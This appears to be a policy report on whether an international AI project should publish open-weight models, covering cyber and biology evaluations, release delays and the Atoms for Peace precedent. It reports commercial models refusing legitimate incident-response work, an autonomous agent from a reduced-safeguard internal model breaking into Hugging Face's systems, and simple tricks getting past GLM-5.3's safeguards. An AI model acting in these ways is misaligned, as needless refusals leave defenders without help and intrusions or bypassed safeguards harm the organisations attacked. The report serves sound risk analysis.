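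Licences don't reliably prevent misuse of released weights. Researchers linked to China's military reportedly built on Llama although Meta's licence prohibited military use (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). A licence like K3's, which places commercial obligations on large hosting companies, can restrain a business with a legal department but won't restrain a criminal.

If the project discovered a dangerous ability after a release, it could take down the download page and publish a safer replacement, as AISI suggests. This would slow the model's spread. Most honest users would move to the newer version, especially if it was better, but people who wanted the dangerous ability would keep the old one.

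### Hacking

Open models have become much better at attacking computer systems and are closer to the frontier than they used to be. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reported tests of two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each model got five attempts at each of 70 separate tasks, some suited to a technically minded beginner and others to a specialist with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier.

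AISI also tested the models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind. In 2025, AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months.

Later that month, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 on the same network (CAISI, 2026).

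| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 11 | None |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 17 | 1 in 10 |
| Leading American models (closed) | 28.5 | 6 or 7 in 10 |

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. A success rate of one in ten also offers limited protection, because an attacker can try again. If attempts are independent, 20 of them have an 88 per cent chance of producing at least one complete attack. AISI estimated that a full run cost only $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models that they matched.

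Repeated attempts are much riskier on a real network, where defenders notice them. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers deliberately left a path through it. CAISI concludes that K3 can attack small, poorly defended companies once someone has given it access to their networks.

K3 did worse at writing new attack software. On a set of 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did so in 20 cases on average. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly reports that K3 was a far more reliable attacker than GLM-5.2 but had no confirmed successes in the hardest set of tests.

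The Decoder wrote that K3's weakness in hacking fitted the accusation that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's models. That is possible, since a model trained on another model's answers can't learn from answers the other model refuses to give. If so, the joint project would remove one limit on open models by publishing a model that is good at hacking, even if that model refused most requests at first.

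AISI warns that the gap it measured between open and closed models may not predict future gaps, because two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large jumps in April 2026 that open models might take longer to match. If the project released a model that capable, outsiders would have its capabilities without waiting for other open models to catch up.

### Biology

The best evidence in biology comes from an experiment reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. A randomly chosen half could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the others had only the internet. Everyone worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together resemble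 making a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better at four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, but even that difference could have been due to chance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

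So few people finished that the main comparison could not have detected a moderate effect. The results rule out a large effect for complete novices using the models of summer 2025, but they are weaker evidence about trained biologists, organised groups or newer models.

The developers had turned off their safety filters for the trial, so participants were in much the same position as someone who has downloaded a model and removed its safeguards. The fine-tuned gpt-oss had scored about the same as o3 in SecureBio's tests, so the findings probably hold for open models of that year too.

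Whether these results will hold for later models depends on why people failed. Some of the difficulty was manual skill. Both groups said that YouTube had helped them most, presumably because it showed them what to do. But the models also often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and people with AI requested the correct materials no more often than people without it. Better models will make fewer such mistakes. People with AI also got further through 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, which suggests that some of them were close to finishing.

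Alexander is reassured by the record of bioterrorism, in which the median attack by a non-state group killed nobody. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small disaster would frighten governments into acting before a large one. He admits that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that a small disaster might not happen in time.

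Open weights also weaken this argument. After a small disaster, governments could ban further releases and stop companies from hosting dangerous models, but copies already on private machines would keep working. If the model used in the first attack was capable of a much worse one, the ban would come too late to prevent it.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model cannot reveal information it never learned, so O'Brien and colleagues tested removing documents about dangerous biology before training. A simple program searched for listed words such as "pathogen". In one version, they dropped every document with two or more of these words, about 8 per cent of the total. In another, for part of the data, they had a small AI model recheck the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing used.

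The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge but much worse on questions about dangerous biology, with some scores no better than guessing. Most importantly, the missing knowledge was hard to restore. O'Brien and colleagues tried to do so with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on those 305 million tokens, and the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of it as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

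The protection failed when the researchers put the information in front of the model. Given a scientific summary containing the answer, a filtered model could use it almost as well as an unfiltered one. A second technique, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material and did block this. Yet no combination of defences survived fine-tuning and supplied documents together. (A person who already has the right documents may not need the model so badly.)

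The experiment used models of 6.9 billion parameters, hundreds of times smaller than K3, and measured knowledge with multiple-choice and similar questions. Larger models may be able to work out some of the missing facts from what remains. OpenAI halved the amount of biology-related text in several of gpt-oss's training datasets, but the model still performed as well in biology as its general ability would predict, perhaps because half the material was enough.

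O'Brien and colleagues also tried filling the gap with false information. They had Claude rewrite biology papers to include errors and mixed the altered papers into the training data. This often increased the models' scores on tests of dangerous biology knowledge, perhaps because these papers still taught them how the subject is written about.

Filtering would suit the joint project in some ways. It doesn't reduce the model's general ability, so the released model would still attract customers. The project could also keep the filtered-out material in a separate database and let trusted scientists use it with the same model on the project's servers, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest for closed models.

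But the project would have to decide before pretraining which models it meant to publish, because methods for removing dangerous knowledge afterwards are the safeguards that fail most easily. Each of those models would need filtered data from the start, or a second version trained on filtered data at extra cost.

Filtering is less promising for hacking, which depends heavily on general programming skill. It also does nothing to slow rival developers, who would still get a strong general model. A government with its own laboratories could supply the missing biology knowledge.

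### Releasing in tiers

Özcan and colleagues, who work at the Centre for Future Generations, reject a simple choice between open and closed. They published their scheme in July 2025 and posted it as a preprint in February 2026. Under it, the evidence about a model's dangers would determine who could have it:

- Anyone could download most models, as they can now.
- Verified researchers could download more dangerous models that are scientifically useful, in the way that medical databases such as UK Biobank share patients' data.
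- Other users could work with a model in a sandbox, a protected environment where they never receive the weights.
- Nobody outside the developer would get a model that could not be released safely in any form.

Özcan and colleagues want safety institutes and specialists in fields such as chemical weapons to set common thresholds. Without these thresholds, one company can withhold a model that another would publish. They contrast Anthropic, which added extra protections to Claude Opus 4 because of the risk that it would help people make weapons, with DeepSeek, whose R1 scored higher on general benchmarks and which anyone could download for free. Nobody had applied a common test for danger to both models, and general benchmarks don't measure danger, so R1's higher scores don't show that it was equally dangerous.

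A joint project with several member governments would be well placed to apply a tiered release policy, but the middle tiers would do little to displace outside developers. A few thousand verified researchers are too small a market, and companies won't move their business to a sandbox. Only models in the open tier could take many customers from outside developers, and stricter thresholds would leave those models further behind what outsiders publish. Copies downloaded by verified users can also leak.

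### The case for publishing anyway

On 24 July 2026, a few days before Moonshot published K3's weights, a group of technology companies released an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), hosted on Microsoft's site. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*, OpenAI and Google joined within a day. More than 250 organisations eventually signed, including Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, Mozilla and several security companies, but Anthropic did not.

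The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified copies are hard to trace. They make three main arguments against banning open weights. Customers who run a model on their own machines keep control of their data and can't be locked in to one supplier. Outside researchers can inspect an open model, find its flaws and improve it. And defenders need models as good as the attackers' to detect and rehearse attacks.

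AISI, which tests these models for danger, agrees with much of the first two points. It notes that nobody can alter or withdraw a model that an organisation runs itself, and that some safety research requires access to the weights. Its team that studies how models work internally uses open ones. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a serious problem for research.

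The argument that open weights help defenders is harder to assess. A hospital or small company that can't afford a security consultant could use a free model to find weaknesses in its own systems. But defenders don't always need the weights, because they can use closed models on their owners' servers, and those are still better at hacking than any open model. AISI regards the months before open models catch up as a chance for defenders to prepare. The letter's case is strongest for organisations that can't send their data to anyone else or that a foreign supplier might cut off.

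Many signatories, including Nvidia, also profit from free models, just as closed laboratories gain from restrictions on them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has warned that safety rules could entrench the largest laboratories.

The AI Frontiers commentary criticises the compromise that OpenAI and Meta seemed to have reached in 2025, to keep the best models closed and publish weaker ones. The joint project plans to do the same. The commentary warns that the compromise would leave everyone else renting essential tools from a handful of companies, and argues that governments should restrict open models only on firm evidence of danger. Its claim that the best models offered criminals only negligible advantages was reasonable in August 2025. Since the hacking tests of July 2026 it is no longer a safe assumption, although it is still defensible for biology.

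If the project were the only source of strong open models, it would face the same complaint. Displacing outside developers would reduce the choice that the letter's signatories want to protect, even if every model the project published were free.

### Washington has not decided

American policy does little to stop anyone from publishing weights. In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up tests of advanced models before release. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks had the testing period cut to 30 days and kept the tests voluntary, and that another official pushed for wording to rule out compulsory licences.

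The resulting framework did not initially cover open-weight models, but officials told companies in August that they might extend it, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026). Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework also states that it does not restrict open models after release. A source in the article said the scheme relies on companies wanting the government's goodwill, which Chinese developers have little reason to seek.

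A ban on Chinese models looked likely for a while. In July, Uren (2026) predicted in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration would almost certainly put some Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, which restricts American firms from supplying them. Zhou found that by mid-October it had not done so and was relying on procurement bans, technical defences against distillation and support for American open models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues against a ban because it would weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation, as it says tariffs on Chinese electric cars have done.

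A ban would help the joint project displace Chinese startups, because they would lose American customers without getting a free model to build on. It would not affect their sales in other countries, but Beijing could restrict those. Uren reports that Beijing was considering its own export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open weights. If it imposed them, Moonshot and Zhipu would lose much of their foreign business, and the project would compete with far fewer free models outside China.

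## How old should a released model be?

A joint project that publishes its older models has to choose how long to hold each one back. To take customers from outside developers, a released model must be at least as good as the best one they offer, so it can't be very old. But the project must also wait long enough for defenders to fix the weaknesses that attackers could exploit with the model.

These aims conflict directly. Let d be the age of the project's model, in months, when it publishes the weights, and let L be the number of months by which the outsiders' best open model trails the project's best. The released model is L − d months ahead of the outsiders' best, so it beats theirs only if d is smaller than L. But the outsiders would have published an equally good model once the project's was L months old, so the release makes its abilities available L − d months early, and defenders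 lose that much preparation time.

If L is four months and the project publishes a model after one, that model is three months ahead of the outsiders' models, but defenders have one month to prepare instead of four. If the project waits five months, defenders lose no preparation time, but customers have no reason to switch to its model.

### Measuring the lag

On 3 December 2026 the best open model was about three months behind the best closed one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time between an open model and the first closed model on public sale that scored at least as high. Raschka used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts old and new models on one scale, because the tests in its main index change between versions.

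| Model | Score | First closed model at that level | Lag on 3 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (best closed model) | 368 | – | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (best open model) | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo (best American open model) | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 177 days |

The lag of open models grows by a day each day until a better one is released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later. Earlier open models were two to six months behind on release: Meta's Llama 3.1 by 71 days, DeepSeek's R1 by 130 and Kimi K3 by 95.

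Forecasts that the lag will disappear have done badly. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extrapolated the shrinking gap on Artificial Analysis' main index to zero on 3 December. Dborin, who founded the AI company Doubleword, did not believe this, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months the whole time. Raschka's measurements above happen to be from the predicted day.

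Cloutier and colleagues warn against judging all models by one fixed set of benchmarks, since each benchmark suits the models of a particular period. Once all the strong models have nearly solved a test, the gaps between them look smaller than they are.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compares models using an index built from many benchmarks. In October 2025 it measured an average lag of three months between open models and the best closed ones. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Mozilla, the gap had shrunk to 5 points by 1 September. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 later scored a record 174, above the earlier trend for such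 models. Open models catch up between closed releases and fall behind again when the next one arrives.

The lag also differs by skill. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3, the best open model at hacking, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. Open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

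CAISI, the American government's AI testing center, found the opposite pattern for the previous GLM model, GLM-5.2, published in June 2026. It judged that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 at hacking, which puts it about six months behind overall and four months behind at hacking.

All these figures compare open models with closed models that customers can buy, but laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. According to *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), a post on an AI Futures Project blog, Anthropic's staff began using a first version of Claude Mythos on 24 February 2026. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) dates the public announcement to 7 April, six weeks later, and even then Anthropic did not put the model on general sale.

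A joint project would know how long ago it finished training each of its models. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best public model by 93 days. If the project were six weeks ahead of that public model, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have trailed the project by about 135 days. The project could then have published a four-month-old model that was still slightly ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Publishing after two months or six

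Suppose the project has no such private lead, its best model scores 368 in December 2026, and its earlier models followed the same path as the public frontier. Straight lines between Raschka's three points give a rough score for a model of any age.

| Age of the released model | Approximate score | Compared with Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 348 | 11 points ahead |
| 3 months | 338 | About level |
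| 4 months | 332 | 5 points behind |
| 6 months | 322 | 15 points behind |

If the project released a model after six months, it would be about as good as Ergo, which people can already download. Most users of open models choose the best one available, so they would stay with Kimi. The release would mainly hurt Amazon and other American developers of open models, whose customers include organisations that avoid Chinese models. A US-led project would then displace developers in its own member countries, while Moonshot would lose almost nothing.

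After two months the project would be 11 points ahead of Kimi, and Moonshot would have a serious competitor. But the best model anyone can download would also be 11 points better, about a third of the gap between Kimi and the frontier.

The lead would not last long either. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro 100 days after K3, so the project would need a new release at least every three months. Progress is uneven, so in some quarters the project might have nothing new of the right age to publish.

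### How much time do defenders need?

The value of waiting depends on how fast defenders work and how soon attackers can get the same ability elsewhere. Commey includes both in a welfare model, which adds up the benefits and harms to society of different ways of releasing a dangerous AI model.

Withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get its abilities. A state agency or a criminal group might steal the weights, distil the model through its owner's servers, buy access through intermediaries or download a foreign equivalent. Commey calls anything good enough for the purpose a substitute, and assigns each group a yearly rate of finding one. Sophisticated attackers have a rate of 0.95, which gives an average wait of 1.05 years. Ordinary defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain free software, have a rate of 0.70, which gives an average wait of 1.43 years.

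At these rates, 61 per cent of sophisticated attackers would have a substitute after a year, but only 50 per cent of defenders would. Publishing the weights then would help the remaining 50 per cent of defenders and 39 per cent of attackers. So if the model is equally useful to both, a long wait favours the attackers. The reverse is true if defenders find substitutes faster, or if the model is much more useful for attack.

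Commey separately considers opportunists, who would misuse a model if it were easy to get but would not look for a substitute. Publishing a model therefore gives them almost all of its ability. Many of them could not run a very large model themselves. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, so an opportunist would have to rent access from a host, which might notice what they were doing. That protection is temporary. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the abilities of frontier models within a year.

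Commey calls the head start for selected defenders a defender-first window. The chance that a defender puts protection in place before both the public release and the attackers' substitute is

m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)t)),

where m is the defenders' yearly rate of deploying protection, s is the attackers' yearly rate of finding a substitute and t is the wait in years. The fraction m/(m + s) is the chance that the defender would win a race against the attacker with no time limit. The part in brackets is the chance that one of them has finished by the time of the public release.

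The table uses m = 2, so a defender takes six months on average. With s = 4, attackers find a substitute after three months on average, roughly as if outsiders published an equivalent model at Kimi's current lag.

| Wait before publication | Defender finishes first, s = 0.95 | Defender finishes first, s = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 35% | 26% |
| 6 months | 52% | 32% |
| 12 months | 64% | 33% |
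| No publication | 68% | 33% |

The values m = 2 and s = 4 are illustrative. Commey's baseline uses a slightly faster m of 2.5 with s = 0.95, and Commey calls those numbers illustrative too, because nobody has measured either rate.

Waiting a year instead of three months raises the defender's chance by 29 percentage points when attackers have few alternatives, but by only 7 points when outsiders publish an equivalent within about three months. A project facing strong outside developers would therefore give up little protection by publishing early, which is the best argument for an early release. If outsiders are slow, waiting protects people much better, and the project also has less need to displace them.

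Speeding up defenders helps them more than a longer wait can. With s = 4, doubling m from 2 to 4 raises the chance to 43 per cent after a wait of only three months, which is higher than it gets with m = 2 even if the project never publishes. The joint project might do better to spend money on installing repairs in hospitals and water companies than to wait longer.

Commey also compares defender-first windows with three alternatives: keeping the model on controlled servers, publishing it at once with safeguards, and publishing it at once with almost none. In the baseline, a defender-first window of 1.72 years does slightly better than immediate publication with safeguards. Commey warns against taking this length as advice, since it is close to the two-year maximum in Commey's model.

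Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate publication with safeguards was best in 43.6 per cent, a defender-first window in 31.3 per cent and permanent control in 18.3 per cent. These shares are weak evidence about the real world because they depend on the ranges of values Commey chose. Permanent control, for example, was best in 7.7 per cent of cases with narrow ranges and 32.3 per cent with wide ones.

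### Giving defenders a head start

Anthropic tried giving defenders a head start with Claude Mythos Preview. It gave the model to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic did not plan to release the weights, so the head start would last until someone else published a comparable model.

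Zhipu did so within five months. Fasano and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 can also build complete attacks on its own, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open model at hacking. If five months were typical, s would be about 2.4, and a defender with m = 2 would finish first at most 45 per cent of the time, however long the project waited.

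Zhipu said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for a much shorter period, two weeks, while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) adds that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation. A two-week delay gives a defender with m = 2 about a 7 per cent chance of finishing first at either attack rate in the table.

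Other developers have published a model's weights anywhere from the same day to most of a year after announcing it. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 and published the largest version 264 days later, while Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights after 11 days. Llama 3.1, R1 and gpt-oss came out on the day they were announced.

Finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the repair, and publishing the repair can show attackers where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. A Glasswing participant who finds thousands of flaws must therefore consider how quickly the repairs will reach users, and m should measure the whole process, from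 getting the model to protecting the last user.

Defenders also differ widely in speed. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* (2026), Papadatos, a critic of publishing dangerous models, says a ransomware gang changes its tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do. One of Commey's cases fits the hospital. With m = 0.5, or two years on average, and s = 4, a full year's wait gives it an 11 per cent chance of finishing first, and even a longer wait could not raise that above one in nine.

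Papadatos was responding to Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, who argues that a system built to stop one attack can stop millions more. Hugging Face has used an open model, GLM-5.2, to defend itself. In July 2026 an autonomous agent broke into parts of the company's systems, and OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to an internal research model it was testing with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face's security team had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. According to Commey's account, the commercial models they tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

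Published weights can therefore raise m for some defenders, which weakens the case for waiting. But a defender-first window could also give incident teams copies, and the public release would then add less. Nobody has measured how often commercial models refuse such work, so one incident isn't enough to tell how much time defenders lose during a wait.

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that open models were already making it pointless to withhold such abilities. The cybersecurity agencies of the five English-speaking intelligence allies had just told organisations to prepare for faster attacks. Preparing should come first, since every organisation needs better defences whatever the project decides. But Glasswing's defenders still had nearly five months with a model that attackers could not download, and they found 10,000 vulnerabilities in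 that time.

The project could also make publication depend on what defenders have done rather than on a fixed date. Commey recommends tying a release to milestones such as tested repairs, protected systems and support for organisations that could not cope alone. *Thoughts on open source AI*, a post written when Meta's Llama 2 was the leading open model, proposes a stricter version based on the practice of security researchers, who tell affected companies about a flaw privately, give them a fixed time to repair it, and then publish. Google allowed 90 days when it broke SHA-1, a widely used method of checking that data has not changed.

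Under the proposal, a developer would test what harm its model could do, tell those affected, and publish the model only when society could withstand that harm. The developer could not set a deadline, so if a repair took ten years, the release would have to wait ten years.

Critics in the comments pointed out that companies would have little reason to hurry and that testers could never rule out every new kind of harm, so the rule might amount to a ban.

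The lack of a deadline would also undermine displacement. A rival drops a training run only if it believes a better free model will arrive on time, and the project could not promise a date that depended on how quickly every hospital updated its computers. In the post's scenario, open models were two years behind closed ones, which would have given a careful process time to finish before outsiders caught up. If the lag were three months, outsiders would usually publish first.

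### Ways around the conflict

The project might publish a model that is good at ordinary work and bad at anything dangerous. It could then set d by how far outsiders lag in ordinary skills, while the loss to defenders would depend on how far outsiders lag in dangerous ones.

Epoch's measurements suggest that it would be hard to release a model that beats outsiders' models at ordinary work without also helping hackers, unless the project altered the model. If outsiders trail by four months in general and six and a half in hacking, a three-month-old model would be one month ahead of theirs at ordinary work but three and a half months ahead in hacking. CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 suggest that it could be done. If outsiders trail by six months in general and four in hacking, a five-month-old model would beat theirs at ordinary work without being better at hacking than what people could already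 download. The project would have to measure both lags before every release, because either could change with the next outside model.

The project could also try to weaken the dangerous skills. Filtering the training data might work for biology, but hacking skill is hard to separate from programming skill.

Office work may be more promising than programming. On a test of professional tasks graded by experts, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, according to Mozilla, which means it would win about 63 per cent of comparisons between the two. In another test, models had to find several facts scattered through a text of a million tokens. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89 per cent and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41 per cent.

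Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed model released in February, was still far better at this than a leading open model in September, more than six months later. A project could aim its older models at lawyers and accountants and protect programmers' tools less well. But the Chinese startups earn much of their money from programming, so this would do the least to displace them in their most important market.

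A lower price or better support could also make up for a model's age. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks each can complete. At the time, the best closed models could finish tasks that take a skilled person up to about 12 hours, roughly 1.7 times the limit for the best open models. Either kind would do for work that takes less than eight hours, so customers with such work gain little from a newer model and might take an older one that was cheaper or easier to use.

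In Mozilla's survey, 24 per cent of developers named maintenance and updates as a difficulty with using open models, 23 per cent named the complexity of running the model, and 22 per cent named the lack of specialised support. Large companies put closed models into production more often than small ones did, but company size made no such difference for open models, which suggests that money alone does not solve these difficulties. Developers of closed models also provide the security and health-privacy certificates that many businesses require. A joint project could pay for these services and publish its models after four or five months, which would take almost no preparation time away from defenders.

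Hosting companies could soon offer the same help with the outsiders' models, unless the project paid only for help with its own. The project would also have to compete with very low prices. In AISI's tests of narrow hacking skills, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on tasks that both models always solved. Low running costs also help attackers, so the project could subsidise hosted use for approved customers instead of making the weights cheaper to run.

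The third option is to publish quickly at first and wait longer once outsiders have given up. Commey's formula shows why the longer wait matters, although it treats the attackers' rate s as fixed, and a joint project would try to lower it. All the probabilities below assume m = 2.

| What the project does | Attackers' rate (s) | Defender finishes first |
|---|---|---|
| Waits 12 months, outsiders carry on | 4 | 33% |
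| Publishes after 3 months, outsiders slow to half speed | 2 | 32% |
| Publishes after 3 months, nobody else has the ability | 0 | 39% |
| Waits 12 months, nobody else has the ability | 0 | 86% |

Halving the attackers' rate roughly makes up for publishing nine months earlier. Even if displacement removed every other source, defenders would finish first only 39 per cent of the time, because attackers would still get a model when the project released its own. Nearly all the benefit comes from then lengthening the wait before release to a year. In practice s would never reach zero, since attackers could still steal a model or get one from a covert programme.

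A longer wait would encourage outsiders to return, since the best free model would be getting older and they could start from the project's last release. Conglomerates would be the quickest to return because they keep their chips and many of their researchers. Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 only two months after GLM-5.2 by improving the same base model. If a developer needs six months to return to the frontier, the project probably can't hold its models back for much longer than that without creating new rivals.

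*Beware delaying public deployment* gives a different reason to avoid long waits. If a laboratory's internal models run far ahead of public ones, the public and most governments don't know what AI can do, and a later release is a sudden jump that nobody has prepared for. The post describes the catastrophic risk from a model like Mythos as quite low and suggests that Anthropic should have released it soon after training. It accepts that a large, steady gap between internal and public models might be best for preventing misuse over the next few years, because defenders would always have better tools than attackers. This would work only if developers had the discipline to maintain the gap.

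Its argument is about any public access to a model, which a project could provide from its own servers without releasing the weights. The warning about jumps still applies to weights, because a project that published nothing for a year and then released a much better model would give attackers a year's progress in one day.

### What changes if the project pauses

A pause leaves the project with a fixed stock of unpublished models. If it always publishes models when they are two months old, its newest model is due for publication two months into the pause, and after that it has none left. That model may well be the reason the project paused, and the members would be unlikely to let anyone download it.

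Suppose outsiders are three months behind when the pause begins and keep working at full speed. If the members publish nothing more, outsiders will match the project's last release after one month and its best unreleased model after three. Publishing the remaining models would delay the first match but not the second, unless the releases slowed the outsiders down. To stay ahead with free models throughout a one-year pause, the project would need to start with a lead of more than a year. With that lead, it would hardly need to displace anyone, and defenders could have most of that year to prepare.

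During a pause, the project could still improve the models it has already published. It could lower their running costs, document them better and support them reliably without building a new frontier model, so a pause would affect this way around the conflict least. Improving the models' ordinary skills is more doubtful because it takes further training, which members who had agreed to stop advancing AI might regard as breaking the pause.

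Longer waits would be hardest to maintain. Outside developers who had given up would know that the free models were about to stop improving, and a paused project could not credibly threaten to release a better one.

A pause would help defenders whatever happened to the outsiders, because defenders could work through the weaknesses that the project's best model finds without a stronger one appearing every few months. How long they had would depend on s. If the project kept its best model private for a year and outsiders matched it within about three months, a defender with m = 2 would finish first a third of the time. At Commey's slower rate of 0.95, the chance would be nearly two-thirds.

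## What did Atoms for Peace share, and what followed?

In the 1950s only a few governments knew how to build nuclear reactors and bombs, and many others wanted to learn. Through a programme called Atoms for Peace, the United States helped other countries obtain research reactors, fuel and training if they promised not to use them for weapons. It also sold enriched uranium, the fuel for most power reactors, so cheaply that its allies had little reason to make their own. These fuel sales are a closer precedent for displacing outside developers than GPS or Intelsat, because the enrichment plants they made unnecessary could also have produced material for bombs.

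### What countries received

In his *Atoms for Peace Speech*, US President Dwight Eisenhower (1953) warned the United Nations that the knowledge behind atomic weapons would eventually reach other countries, possibly all of them. He proposed a bank of nuclear materials. According to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Age Timeline* (1993), the nuclear powers would give weapons-grade uranium and other materials to a new international agency, which would share them with other countries for peaceful uses such as farming. Nobody could use the material in the bank for bombs.

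The nuclear powers never deposited much nuclear material. The United States instead helped countries through bilateral agreements, which Congress made possible by rewriting the Atomic Energy Act in 1954. Turkey signed the first in June 1955, and by the early 1960s the United States had nearly forty partners. The Soviet Union ran a similar programme for its allies.

Many partners wanted a research reactor, which produces neutrons for experiments and medicine instead of electricity. The United States offered to pay half the cost, up to $350,000. The American company General Atomics sold about thirty TRIGA reactors abroad. The world has had more than 800 research reactors in about 70 countries, counting all suppliers and the reactors that countries built for themselves.

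Many of these reactors ran on highly enriched uranium, which a country can also use in a bomb. Over several decades the United States exported about 25 tonnes of it to some 30 countries, enough in principle for several hundred weapons. From 1978 it worked to convert the reactors to safer fuel and bring the old fuel home. Published model weights could not be recalled in this way.

Atoms for Peace also shared knowledge. In 1955 the United States opened a school for foreign nuclear engineers at the Argonne laboratory near Chicago. That August, scientists at a United Nations conference in Geneva described research that their governments had kept secret, including how to separate plutonium from used fuel.

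### Few inspectors at first

In return for this help, a country promised to use it peacefully and to let inspectors check. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957, was supposed to do much of the checking. The agency is now best known for its part in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons (Davenport 2022, *The Evolution of a Nonproliferation Icon*), but it had little to inspect in its first few years.

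The Agency could inspect only what it had supplied or what governments chose to place under its supervision, so a country could show inspectors one reactor and keep them out of another. Its first rules, agreed in 1961, covered only reactors below 100 megawatts, and its inspectors made their first visit in 1962, to a small reactor in Norway. It had no rules for plants that separate plutonium until 1966.

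Israel had a small American research reactor at Nahal Soreq, which was open to inspection. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) describes how France meanwhile built Israel a large reactor and a plutonium plant at Dimona, gave it a weapon design and let Israeli observers watch French nuclear tests. By 1967 Israel could assemble a bomb. The American reactor stayed peaceful, but that was no evidence that the rest of the country's programme was peaceful.

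The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, closed much of this gap. Members without nuclear weapons had to accept inspection of all their nuclear material. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined.

### India's reactor

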